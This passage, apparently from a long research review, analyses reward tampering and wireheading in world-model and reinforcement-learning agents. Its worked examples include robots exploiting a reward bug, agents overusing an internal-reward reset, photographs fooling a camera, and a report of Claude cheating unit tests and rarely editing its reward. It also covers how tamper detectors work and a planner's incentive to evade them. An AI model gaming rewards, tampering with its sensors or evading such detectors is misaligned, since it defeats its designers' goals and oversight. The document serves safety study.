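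Victoria Krakovna, who worked on the 2021 analysis with Everitt, asked Demski whether the delusion box belongs to the easy problem or the hard one. Krakovna thought it must be a third kind, because it isn't solved by evaluating plans with the current function or by having people approve each action. Everitt took a similar view. He matched the easy problem to reward-function tampering and the hard one to tampering with the feedback that trains the reward function, so input tampering belonged to neither.

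Demski replied that the delusion box also has an easy and a hard version. In the easy version, the agent's model represents the box correctly, so a model-based utility gives it no reason to enter. Even if it enters by accident, it gets no reward as long as it knows what has happened. The hard version arises because nobody can build a perfect model of the real world. Demski asked how designers could guarantee that an agent with an imperfect model avoids "generalized delusion boxes". Demski and Garrabrant explain that an agent can't store a complete description of the world because it is part of the world and smaller than the whole. A cup robot that has learned all about photographs could still choose a plan that relies on a mirror or a camera fault that its model gets wrong.

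## Planning with a utility function and being trained on its output

To choose by evaluation, an agent must use its reward function to compare predicted futures before it acts, as Hibbard's agent does with its utility function. The reward formula does not show whether an agent does this. LeWorldModel and GORDON both measure the distance to a goal vector. LeWorldModel's planner searches for actions that make this distance small, while GORDON's training program computes it after each action and uses it to adjust a policy.

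An agent that chooses actions by evaluating them with its utility function gains nothing by changing that function, like the chess program that does not reset its utility. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Schmidhuber's 2007 work on Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function.

### Three robots and one bug

Suppose a bug lets the cup robot overwrite its reward program's output with 1 by tapping the counter in a certain rhythm. In each episode, the robot either tries to move the cup, which succeeds 90% of the time and then gives a reward of 1, or taps the rhythm, which always gives a reward of 1 but leaves the cup on the counter. These numbers are invented. Three robots have the same body and the same bug, and each taps the rhythm once by accident.

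The first robot plans with a fixed function that gives a predicted state 1 if the cup is in the drawer and 0 otherwise. Moving the cup scores 0.9. The robot's model already predicted that tapping leaves the cup where it was, and the accident confirms this, so tapping scores 0. The robot does not use the reward program's output of 1 when it calculates these scores.

Another robot has only a policy, which moves the cup with probability 0.98 and taps with probability p = 0.02. A policy-gradient method trains it by making an action more likely when the reward beats the average b, here 0.9. With two actions and a learning rate of 1, the accident raises the logarithm of the odds of tapping by

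2 × (r − b) × (1 − p) = 2 × 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.196.

The probability of tapping rises from 2.0% to 2.4%, which makes the next accident more likely. If every later update had its average size, the robot would be tapping in half its episodes after about 240 more episodes, and eventually in nearly all of them, without ever predicting a reward.

The last robot plans with a reward head that it fits to the rewards it has received. Before the accident, it had no data on tapping. Suppose the head predicted a reward of 0 for it. If the head is then trained on the stored episode until it fits, the prediction becomes 1. That is higher than 0.9, so the robot taps in the next episode. If each accident moved the prediction only halfway to the reward received, the predictions after the first four accidents would be 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.94, and the robot would switch to tapping after the fourth.

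| Robot | Before the accident | After the accident | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a fixed function | Tapping scores 0 | Tapping scores 0 | Moves the cup |
| Policy trained on rewards | Taps with probability 2.0% | Taps with probability 2.4% | Usually moves the cup, but drifts toward tapping |
| Planner with a reward head | Tapping scores 0 | Tapping scores 1 | Taps |

Only the planner with the fixed function behaves like Hibbard's agent. It models the reward program's output as it does any other fact about the kitchen, and its utility doesn't depend on that number. DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel are built this way, while RIG and GORDON train policies. TD-MPC2 plans with a reward head that takes the action as an input, so the head could learn to predict high reward for tapping. The Dreamer agents train a policy on a reward head's predictions, so the head could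 learn to predict high reward for tapping, and the policy could then learn to tap. For Dreamer 4, the recordings would have to include an accidental tap with a reward label attached.

The fixed function only keeps the planner from tampering with the score. A planner whose latent state describes a single frame will still hold up the photograph, because the predicted state itself is misleading.

### What a planner gains and what it risks

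Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, calls the planner's method direct optimization because it searches for the best action anew in each situation. A trained policy is amortized, meaning that the optimization happens during training and the network then maps each situation straight to an action. A direct optimizer searches for actions that lead to high reward, while an amortized one uses reward only for training updates, and the agent repeats and generalizes whatever earned reward in the past.

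The planner's protection therefore has a drawback. With enough computing time, a direct optimizer can act very differently from how it has acted before, so an error in its utility function matters a great deal. Millidge expects an amortized agent to stay closer to its training data, which makes the choice of data matter as well as the choice of reward. On this view, the robot with the trained policy is more likely to pick up the tapping habit, while the planner is more likely to find an error in its function that nobody has thought of.

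Most strong systems combine the methods, usually by having a learned policy propose plans or a learned value function score the states where plans end. Combining them doesn't necessarily reintroduce tapping. In LeCun's design, the fast policy learns to imitate the planner's choices, so if the planner never taps, the policy has no tapping to imitate. The policy could still go wrong in situations the planner's choices did not cover. Millidge also leaves open whether training could produce a network that runs its own search internally, though networks with a fixed number of layers seem poorly suited to it.

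### An internal reward that the agent can refill

Metoyer's experiments, in which a reset action cut the number of successful runs from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80, put a trained policy in this position with a reward computed from the agent's own variables. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step and falls when the agent meets it. The sum of their squares is the drive D, which starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The internal reward is the fall in the drive,

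r_t = D_t − D_{t+1}.

Over an episode these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so they can total at most 0.75. Reaching the goal adds up to 1 more, or about 0.98 for a route of 17 steps. The reset action sets all three needs to zero, so using it on the first step gives the whole 0.75 and leaves little more to gain from reducing the drive.

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, in four settings of 20 runs each. The registered test counted a run as adopting the reset action if it averaged at least one press per episode, and all 80 runs did. This is a weak result because the failing agents' episodes lasted more than 600 steps, and an agent choosing among its seven actions at random would press about 91 times in 640 steps. Metoyer gives the same warning and prefers to measure the share of steps spent on the reset, which ranged from 6%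 to 27% between settings, compared with 14% for random choice. Overall, the policies stayed close to random, picking up the key in 73–92% of episodes but opening the door in only 14–17%.

The fall in task success is much firmer evidence:

| Task and setting | Solved with the reset action | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal; needs grow by 1/160 per step | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| The same, without rescaling PPO's updates in each batch | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
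| Key, door and goal; needs grow by 1/40 per step | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| The same, without rescaling PPO's updates in each batch | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Second task, with a locked door and a ball to pick up | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Agents with only the task reward solved the first task in 11 of 20 runs. So the internal reward helped a lot when the agent couldn't refill it, but hurt performance when it could.

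The reward did not favor this behavior. When Metoyer replayed the trained policies, they earned about 0.7 in total, while the best routes to the goal earned at least 1.46. Metoyer found the best policy, which resets once or twice on the way to the goal, by value iteration on a smaller grid. Value iteration computes the value of every state from the rewards reachable from it. So under nearly the same reward, an agent that evaluates futures completes the task, while an agent trained on the reward with PPO fails. The evaluating agent still tampers, because the reward depends on the needs and the reset actually lowers them. This is close to what Everitt and Hutter call direct wireheading, which choosing actions by evaluating futures does not prevent.

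An optimal agent would lose little without the reset. On the small grid, with slow-growing needs, a penalty of 0.0114 per press was enough to make the best policy stop using it. With PPO, a penalty of 0.01 raised the number of successful runs only from 1 to 3 of 20, while a penalty of 0.1 restored success in all 20.

Metoyer's explanation is that agents acting almost at random already press often enough to keep the needs low, though the experiments do not test this. The replayed agents collected 93–96% of the maximum internal reward, so the frequent small rewards may have obscured the rare reward for reaching the goal. Of the 77 runs that reached the goal early on but failed in the end, only 7 had ever partly learned to reach it, so most of the failures were not cases of an agent abandoning a task it had learned.

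### Searching for a better internal reward

A better-chosen internal reward might resist the shortcut. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for one automatically. Each candidate reward had four needs, tied to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing something. Twelve numbers set how much each need mattered, how far an event relieved it and how fast it grew back. Metoyer generated 240 candidates, half at random and half with CMA-ES, a method that concentrates its samples around earlier successes, and scored each by how well PPO agents learned two tasks with it.

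The reward that CMA-ES found raised agents' success rate on a task that the search had never used. The rate averaged 0.457 over training, against 0.004 with the task reward alone. Metoyer then retrained agents with this reward on one of the original tasks and added a free reset action. Average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and solved runs fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Agents with only the task reward had averaged 0.286, although with different random seeds. The search could not favor rewards that withstand a reset, because none of its agents had a reset action.

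Both sets of experiments show that computing the reward inside the agent does not keep it safe when the agent is trained on that reward. The formula was fixed, and no outside program sent the internal reward. RIG and GORDON also train policies on rewards from an internal formula, so an action that easily moved their latent vectors toward the goal might do similar damage, although neither set of experiments tested an encoder.

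Metoyer's experiments provide almost no evidence about latent planners such as LeWorldModel. The agents had no world model or goal vector and did not compare plans. Their needs were quantities to satisfy, not beliefs about where a key or a cup is. The results also come from small grid worlds and essentially one configuration of PPO, with a reset that was available at every step and usually carried no penalty.

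### Whether training on reward produces an agent that wants reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that reward in policy-gradient training strengthens whatever computations led to it. He argued that this does not imply that the agent comes to value reward, any more than it comes to value the learning rate.

In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of spotting trash and picking it up. Later the robot works out that the button causes these updates. Its training has not strengthened choices aimed at getting the button pressed, and seizing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash, which is a bad outcome by its current standards.

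Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward, such as trash ending up in cans. He adds that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness without making them care mainly about it. Theorems that guarantee a reward-maximizing policy assume that the agent tries every action, which no real robot does. But Turner grants that a robot that hits the button while exploring will become more likely to hit it again, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it does.

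Metoyer's agents had the button within reach from the start, so their failure does not contradict Turner. Turner's argument is also mainly about policies without a planner. Turner accepts that AIXI would maximize reward, but one critic complained that the argument treats planning systems like AlphaZero as annoying exceptions when they are the more interesting case. The reward-head robot is such a case, since it chose tapping as soon as its head had learned to predict reward for tapping.

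Machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio told Turner at a workshop that he disagreed. A commenter suggested that both were right, because training searches for a policy with high reward, but the resulting policy need not pursue reward. Turner replied that Bengio had been talking about the trained policies. Another reader, Olli Järviniemi, endorsed the essay, withdrew the endorsement and then restored it, adding that reward-seeking was nonetheless very likely and citing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on unit tests as an example.

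In December 2025, Turner replied that cheating on tests exploits a badly specified task, which differs from pursuing the reward signal. Turner cited an Anthropic experiment that nudged Claude toward editing its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner also gave up one of the 2022 arguments, which assumed that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it from the start.

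*Physics of RL* (2026) works out when this might happen in a toy model where each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about the reward or doesn't. In this model, reasoning about reward can start out rare and still take over if it helps on average, carries over between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do, and the training tasks are varied enough. The model uses simplifications that its author calls unrealistic, such as sorting every attempt into one of two types.

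A commenter on that post pointed out that the debate mixes two questions: whether an agent plans ahead, and whether it treats the process that produces its reward as part of the world it can change. The robot with the trained policy doesn't plan but still learns to change that process. The reward-head robot plans and chooses to change it. The planner with a fixed function takes the process as given. The commenter's example of this last case is a health assistant whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. It leaves its reward signal alone but forces the user to exercise forever. Choice by evaluation rules out tampering with the reward, but preventing harms like the forced exercise depends on the condition of correct reading.

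### Byrnes and Demski on learned value functions

Steven Byrnes and Abram Demski disagreed about how to classify an agent with a learned value function. Byrnes had described a brain-like agent that imagines possible futures and scores them with a value function, which a reward signal keeps correcting. Demski thought the value function was pointless if the agent could add up the rewards along each imagined future, and that the agent should have direct access to the function that calculates those rewards. Demski said that using a learned predictor of reward was "asking for trouble" because it brings back the easy wireheading problem, but that hard-coding the reward function was asking for trouble too.

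Byrnes replied that direct access is often impossible because the reward may depend on something like whether a person will be pleased. He also thought his agent still fit what Demski called the observation-utility design, in which an agent scores predicted futures with its own function rather than trying to raise a number it will receive. The value function serves as the utility function, and the reward signal occasionally revises it from outside. Such an agent might come to want wireheading if a revision pushed it that way, but it would not want this automatically.

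The reward-head robot shows the limit of this defense. Before the accident, its head gives tapping a score of 0, so the robot has no reason to tap, and Byrnes is right that it chooses by its present function. The accident then edits the function, and tapping becomes the best available plan under the new one. The robot satisfies choice by evaluation throughout, but it fails the next condition, a fixed reward function. Designs such as decoupled approval and modification-considering learning try to prevent such edits.

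Demski found the defense reasonable but called the situation a mess, because it is hard to see what feedback could rule out the hypothesis that the reward signal is the goal. Everitt and Hutter ran into the same problem when trying to learn a utility function from rewards. Demski therefore doubted that reward should be the only kind of feedback people give. Byrnes agreed that the problem was unsolved, and noted that an agent that understands the editor may have a reason to interfere with it to keep its current values.

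## Whether a model learned from sensors can tell tampering from real change

An agent whose reward is computed from its beliefs gains nothing by putting a photograph in front of its camera if it correctly believes it is seeing a photograph. But the agent learns those beliefs through the same sensors it can tamper with. The condition of informative observations therefore requires the sensor record to contain enough information to distinguish tampering from real change.

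### When no data can settle the question

Suppose a camera shows a diamond in the goal area, where there was none before. Hypothesis M is that the diamond has moved there. Hypothesis C is that a picture of a diamond covers the lens and the real one is still where it was. By Bayes' rule, the odds of M against C after a series of observations are

odds before × P(o₁ | M) / P(o₁ | C) × P(o₂ | M) / P(o₂ | C) × …

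where each probability also takes account of the agent's actions and earlier observations. If M and C give the same probability to every observation under every possible action, each ratio is 1 and the odds never move. An agent that starts at even odds will still give M a probability of 0.5 after a million images. A larger network or a better learning algorithm would not help, because the two hypotheses don't differ in anything the agent can receive.

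Now put a scale under the goal area. It reads "heavy" with probability 0.9 under M and 0.2 under C. After one "heavy" reading, the probability of M is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82.

A "light" reading would have lowered the probability of a diamond to 0.11. If another independent sensor with the same error rates also detects a diamond, the probability rises from 0.82 to about 0.95.

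The figure of 0.2 holds only if whoever covered the lens left the scale alone. An agent that also puts a stone on the scale raises that figure to 0.9, and the probability of M goes back to 0.5. Extra sensors help only to the extent that tampering with one leaves the others working.

### What breaks the tie in practice

Exact ties are rare, because an agent usually has more evidence than the current image, most importantly a record of its own actions. Hibbard describes an environment with three hidden variables and a switch, and argues that the agent will notice that while the switch is on, its sensors always show the values it wrote itself. If it writes random values for 20 steps, a sensor still showing the environment would match them all by chance about once in a million tries.

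Observations from before and after the tampering also help a model tell tampering from real change. Hibbard's agent can discover the hidden variables only from steps with the switch off. If the switch had always been on, the shortest model would be that the sensors show what the agent writes, with no hidden variables. The goal of guessing the unobserved variable would then match nothing in the model. Everitt and colleagues also rely on untampered observations in their grid world, where the agent starts with a clear lens and can clear it again later.

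A preference for simple models helps choose between some of the remaining models that fit the data equally well. The rule "covering the lens also moves the diamond" fits any record in which the lens stays covered, but it needs an extra clause. If that clause takes ten bits, Hibbard's prior favors the ordinary rule, that covering the lens doesn't move the diamond, by 1,024 to 1. These odds come from the prior, not the data, so they are only as reliable as the assumption that the world is simple in the agent's language.

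With these clues, a world model could plausibly learn how putting a photograph in front of a camera changes its images, if something sometimes blocks the lens in the training data.

### Corrupted rewards

The same limit applies to an agent that tries to learn the true reward from an unreliable signal. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives each state a true reward and a corruption function that turns it into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper measures performance by *regret*, the true reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the real situation.

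They prove a "no free lunch" theorem: if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, then the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image that produces the same observed rewards. In the mirror world, every true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption changes to compensate. With invented numbers for the house robot:

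| Place | Observed reward | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In world A the shower corrupts the reward, and in world B the kitchen does. A robot that spends a fraction f of its time in the shower loses 0.8f per step in world A and 0.8(1 − f) in world B. It minimizes its worst-case loss by splitting its time evenly, which loses 0.4 per step in either world, half of what the worst policy loses.

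The theorem allows any kind of corruption, so we can conclude little from it about robots whose sensors mostly work. But the problem remains under milder assumptions. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues also consider environments where only a few states are corrupt, the agent can always get from any state to any other, and high rewards are common. Even there, a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward purely as evidence about the true one can do almost as badly as possible. With ten risky states, two of them corrupt, its long-run loss can reach 0.9 per step out of a maximum of 1. An agent that cares about the true state and uses its signals as evidence therefore also needs evidence about which signals to distrust.

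An ordinary reinforcement learner learns the reward of a state only by visiting it, so it never gets evidence that contradicts a corrupt reading. An agent can do better if it can also learn about a state from elsewhere, for example from stories or from a person's careful evaluation of a situation. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn all the true rewards provided it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With q = 1, three states are enough, because at least two of the three observations will be correct. The designers still have to know that q is small, and the agent can't learn this from the rewards themselves.

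### What a model could infer and what it represents

Even when the sensor record contains enough information to tell tampering from real change, the model may not use it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that answers questions about the weather from station reports. The station's wind gauge jams and keeps showing "no wind". A capable AI will ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements if it learns of the fault and its reward depends on the real weather. The paper also cites a theorem by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to perform optimally under every change to its environment must have learned the environment's true causal structure. This is a reason to expect very capable agents to represent tampering correctly, but only if those changes include changes to the sensors.

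A network trained to predict observations has a weaker requirement to meet, which is to keep its average error low. Suppose a covered lens clears in one training step out of 100,000, and remembering where the diamond was reduces prediction error by 5 bits at that moment. The average reduction is 0.00005 bits per step. Tracking the light from the window, which affects every frame, reduces average error far more. Training a model to predict only rewards does even less to make it remember the diamond, since it can merge states that have the same reward.

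In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) measured a gap of this kind in a small simulated world where one network teaches another which actions harm people. When the teacher's training loss counted only situations that came up as the other network acted, its measured error was one in a million. Over all combinations of situation and action, the error was 13–27%. Training the teacher on actions the other network had not chosen removed the gap. These networks judged harm and did not predict images, but a world model's loss also fails to measure errors on events missing from its training data.

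### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if the model represents the truth, the reward function still has to find it among everything else in the belief state. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed this as the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or training an AI to report what it knows, whatever form that knowledge takes inside it. As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarizes their distinction, training might produce a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence people can see.

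The cup robot's reward function faces this choice. Let x be the robot's belief that the cup is in the drawer, and y its belief that people watching the camera feed would think so. If nobody tampers with anything during training, x and y are equal in every example. Any reward function of the form

R = w·x + (1 − w)·y

with w between 0 and 1 then fits people's labels equally well. When the robot holds up the photograph, x stays at 0 and y becomes 1, so the reward is 1 − w. The designers need w = 1, but nothing in the labels favors it. A planner that encodes a single frame at the goal is worse off, because its latent state contains something like y and has no separate record of x.

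Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this for an AI that answers questions and gets feedback from an evaluator. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that the AI itself considers most probable. Their results depend on when the evaluator makes mistakes:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the AI can learn the pattern, then every fully capable AI will end up predicting the evaluator instead of answering honestly.
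- If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, training may still produce an AI that predicts the evaluator. This holds for any training method that has no preference among the AIs that perform optimally in training.

Because of the proviso about preference, the theorem does not cover methods that look inside the AI or favor some kinds of solution over others. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise suggests that better human feedback may not be enough and that training may need some form of regularization, an added pressure toward the desired kind of solution. It also warns that a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, might pick up the beliefs of a character the model is simulating instead of the model's own.

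*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, from August 2026, takes another approach. It trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality, with each evaluator's quality given as input. The hope is that in use, the model can respond as if to an ideal evaluator, even though one was absent from training. For the cup robot, this would mean labeling some scenes from one blurry camera, others from several cameras, and others after opening the drawer, which would give the network examples where x and y differ. The network would still have to extrapolate from the best available evaluator to a perfect one, which is the risky step according to the theorem of Friedl and colleagues.

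### The pointers problem and changes of ontology

Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its designers describe the world with the same variables. The alignment researcher John Wentworth drops this assumption in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about things like trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from their senses and never observe directly. Wentworth therefore describes human values as a function of the latent variables in people's own models of the world. The problem is to work out which things in the world, or in an AI's model, correspond to those variables.

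People sometimes value things that don't exist, such as the happiness of ghosts. They also sometimes value real things that no observation will ever reveal, as when someone hopes that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living well. People can therefore care about the difference between two worlds even when no data could tell them apart. An AI that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds will learn something other than these values. In Wentworth's example, people rank worlds low when the pictures happen to show mass graves, and the AI concludes that they prefer massacres to stay out of the news.

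An AI that uses people's model of the world may predict badly, but a better model may not define the variables people care about. Wentworth is more hopeful about concepts like "tree", because trees form a repeating pattern that even a very different mind would find useful for prediction. A cup in a drawer is similar to a tree in this respect, so the robot's designers have a much easier case than they would with "the user is satisfied".

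The correspondence can also break when the agent's model changes. If the change affects only how the model encodes its beliefs, designers can repair the reward function by translating between the old encoding and the new one.

The reward function is harder to repair when the model changes what it distinguishes, as it does when it learns about tampering. A robot that has never seen a misleading image may have a single variable for "the drawer contains a cup" and "the camera shows a cup in the drawer". Once it learns that a photograph of a cup can produce the same camera image, that variable splits in two. The designers' reward function was correct for the old variable, but it doesn't determine which new variable to use. Refitting it to the original examples does not help, because the new variables agree on all of them.

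### Experiments on detecting measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a detector can find the right variable in practice. It used four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether some outcome occurred. When all the measurements are positive, the example is a "real positive" if the outcome occurred and a "fake positive" if it did not. Each dataset has a small trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and a larger untrusted part, where they may be wrong. The detector gets the text and the measurements but never the true outcomes.

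The vault dataset contains short Python programs. Each vault starts with a diamond in it, and then a "robber" and a "protector" each run a few lines of code. Three measurements check the shine and hardness of the vault's contents and whether its printed description includes a diamond. In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has overwritten the methods that compute the shine and the description. Of the 20,000 untrusted training examples, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake ones.

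Roger and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model to predict the measurements, which makes it comparable to a world model trained on sensor readings. They then tried several ways of extracting the true outcome from it. One of the best was to probe for evidence of tampering:

1. Take the untrusted examples where the measurements disagree with one another, which suggests that something interfered.
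2. Train a probe on the model's internal activity to separate these from the trusted examples.
3. Use the probe to score the examples where every measurement is positive. The ones that resemble the inconsistent examples are more likely to be fakes.

Telling tampering from real change requires more than one measurement. If an agent tampers with three sensors and each attempt independently works 90% of the time, all three succeed in 73% of cases. In nearly all other cases, the sensors give contradictory readings, which the detector can learn from.

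The score for each technique is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | The diamond is still there | Shine, hardness, printed description | 25,000 | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The AI reaches the target | The bank's website, a call to the bank, transaction records | 3,825 | The probe for tampering did best but was far from perfect |
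| Edited texts | The text meets a certain condition | Positive emotions, predictions, film references | 5,313 | The same probe beat the baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on the true outcomes |
| Short programs | The program is correct | 5 to 10 test results | 113,560 | No technique clearly beat the baselines |

The paper is inconsistent about how well the techniques did on the vault programs. Its discussion describes them as almost matching a probe trained on the true outcomes, but its detailed results report a large gap.

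On the stories, probes trained only on the trusted examples scored below 0.5, so they tended to rank the fakes above the real cases. The choice between x and y leads us to expect this failure, because a reading that is right on clean data can generalize in the wrong direction. The two datasets where detection went worst contain no cases of failed tampering that leave strong evidence behind. Roger and colleagues suspect this makes those datasets unrealistic, but it may also mean that detection works mainly against clumsy tampering. They didn't train any agent to avoid detection, though a planner would have an incentive to avoid it if its reward depended on the detector. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues still listed benchmarks like these as future work.

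### Prediction errors as an alarm

A simpler alarm compares what the agent's world model predicted with what its sensors then show. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) tests this with trained DreamerV3 agents. At each step the model predicts the next 16 observations, and the alarm signal is the average absolute difference between those predictions and the actual observations.

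They then changed the environment without warning. When they raised gravity by 50%, a simulated walking figure fell to its knees and the error rose with each fall. When they hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick, the error peaked clearly and then returned to normal. Some other changes did not raise the average error above the noise, although they were often visible in individual variables.

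A test with a simulated robot arm shows how hard it would be to set a threshold for the error. While the arm held a ball in place, the error was about 0.4. It rose to about 1.0 after Domberg and Schildbach tripled the gear ratio of the elbow joint. But it had reached about 1.5 earlier in the run, when the unaltered arm was fetching the ball. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have stopped the arm during normal work. Domberg and Schildbach stress that the error shows only that something is unusual, and that judging its importance takes knowledge of the task.

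These tests changed the physics and left the sensors working, so they don't show how the alarm would respond to tampering. If the cup robot's model was never trained on a photograph in front of the lens, its prediction error should jump when the picture appears. The error should then fall again, because a still photograph is easier to predict than a kitchen, and an alarm based only on the current error would stop while the lens was still covered. If the model can predict exactly what the camera will show, the error stays low and can't distinguish planned tampering from any other action that went as predicted.

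## What value-equivalent and reward-predictive latent states refer to

Training a world model to predict camera images puts some pressure on it to retain information about a hidden diamond, because the diamond may come back into view. Several strong agents instead learn their latent states mainly from rewards, which carry much less information than images. Whether such an agent meets the condition of task-bearing beliefs depends on which facts its latent state must encode to predict rewards.

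### Models that only have to get the updates right

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model with limited capacity should represent only what matters for planning. Planners often work out how much each state is worth by repeating a *Bellman update*. It starts from any function v that gives each state a number, then looks one step ahead:

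(T_π v)(s) = expected value of r(s, a) + γ v(s′)

Here the policy π chooses the action a, and the environment determines the next state s′. Repeating the update many times turns any starting function into v_π, the total discounted reward that the policy earns from each state.

A model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if its updates match the environment's for every policy and function in the set. Suppose that pushing the cup into the drawer leaves it on the left side with probability 0.3 and on the right with probability 0.7. If every function in the set gives both sides the same number, a model that always predicts the left side is value equivalent. Adding a function that gives the left side 1 and the right side 0 rules this model out, because the environment's update includes 0.3γ and the model's includes γ.

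Each new pair of a policy and a function adds one equation per state, so a larger set of pairs leaves fewer models that satisfy every equation. With 10 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities contain 360 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues prove that m independent policies and k independent functions leave at most 10 × (40 − mk) of them free. Four policies and five functions leave at most 200 free, and doubling the number of functions to ten leaves none.

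The full set of policies and functions determines the dynamics. For a policy that chooses action a in state s, the update returns r(s, a) if v is 0 everywhere, and r(s, a) + γ p(j | s, a) if v is 1 in state j and 0 elsewhere. A model that matches both results for every s, a and j therefore has the true rewards and transition probabilities.

### Proper value equivalence and MuZero

A model that must match the environment on every function can't ignore irrelevant facts. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore require only that each policy in a chosen set has the same value function v_π in the model as in the environment. Many models can meet this condition even when the set contains every policy. If the set contains at least every deterministic policy, planning in any of these models yields a policy that is optimal in the real environment.

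Such a model can still be wrong about how the environment changes. In a grid world with four rooms, one properly value-equivalent model predicted diagonal moves that the environment doesn't allow, yet gave every policy the correct value. This error is harmless for an agent that only maximizes reward, but it is a serious problem if designers want to define a utility over the locations the model predicts.

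MuZero is the best-known agent of this kind. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) defines it with three functions:

- s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ) encodes the observations into a latent state.
- rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) predicts the reward and the next latent state after an action.
- pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ) predicts the policy and the value from a latent state.

MuZero's training penalizes errors only in predicted rewards, values and moves. Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under some simplifying assumptions, minimizing MuZero's loss also minimizes an error in proper value equivalence, but only for the policy currently collecting the data. The guarantee about planning requires proper value equivalence for every deterministic policy. When the researchers added a loss for past policies, MuZero's median score on 57 Atari games improved somewhat.

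### The cup in the drawer and the doctored camera

Suppose the cup robot's reward comes from the designers' program that checks each image. The robot can be in one of three situations:

| Situation | Where the cup is | Reward per step | After waiting | After a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | Counter | 0 | Counter | Counter |
| Drawer | Drawer | 1 | Drawer | Counter |
| Photograph | Counter | 1 | Photograph | Counter |

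A reset puts the cup back on the counter and takes anything off the lens. In that situation, the robot can also move the cup, which works 90% of the time, or hold up the photograph, which works 95% of the time. A failed attempt changes nothing, and neither action has any effect in the other two situations.

With γ = 0.9, waiting forever is worth 10 in both the drawer and the photograph situation. A reset ends the reward in both. No sequence of actions produces different rewards in the two situations.

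*Bisimulation* is a way of grouping states that have this property. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, use a graded version, the bisimulation metric, which defines the distance between two states as

d(s₁, s₂) = max over actions of (1 − c) × |difference in reward| + c × (distance between the next states),

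where c is a number below 1. When the next state is uncertain, the last term measures the distance between probability distributions. With c = 0.9, waiting gives the drawer and the photograph a distance of d = 0 + 0.9d, so d = 0. The drawer and the counter have d = 0.1 + 0.9d, so d = 1.

Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), trains an encoder to make the distance between two latent vectors equal a version of this metric that follows the current policy's actions. An encoder that fully achieved this would give the drawer and the photograph the same vector. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues wanted an encoder for driving that ignores clouds, weather and the time of day. The same training teaches the encoder to ignore a photograph on the lens if the photograph makes no difference to the reward.

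*DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) trains the latent state to predict the reward and the next latent state. In this example, an encoder makes no error on either prediction whether it merges the two situations or keeps them apart, so the training allows the merger but doesn't require it.

Merging the states makes it impossible to define the intended utility. Let z be the shared vector and z₀ the vector for the counter. Any utility over latent states gives z a single number u(z), whether the cup is in the drawer or only in the photograph. The expected utilities after one attempt are

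moving the cup: 0.9 u(z) + 0.1 u(z₀)

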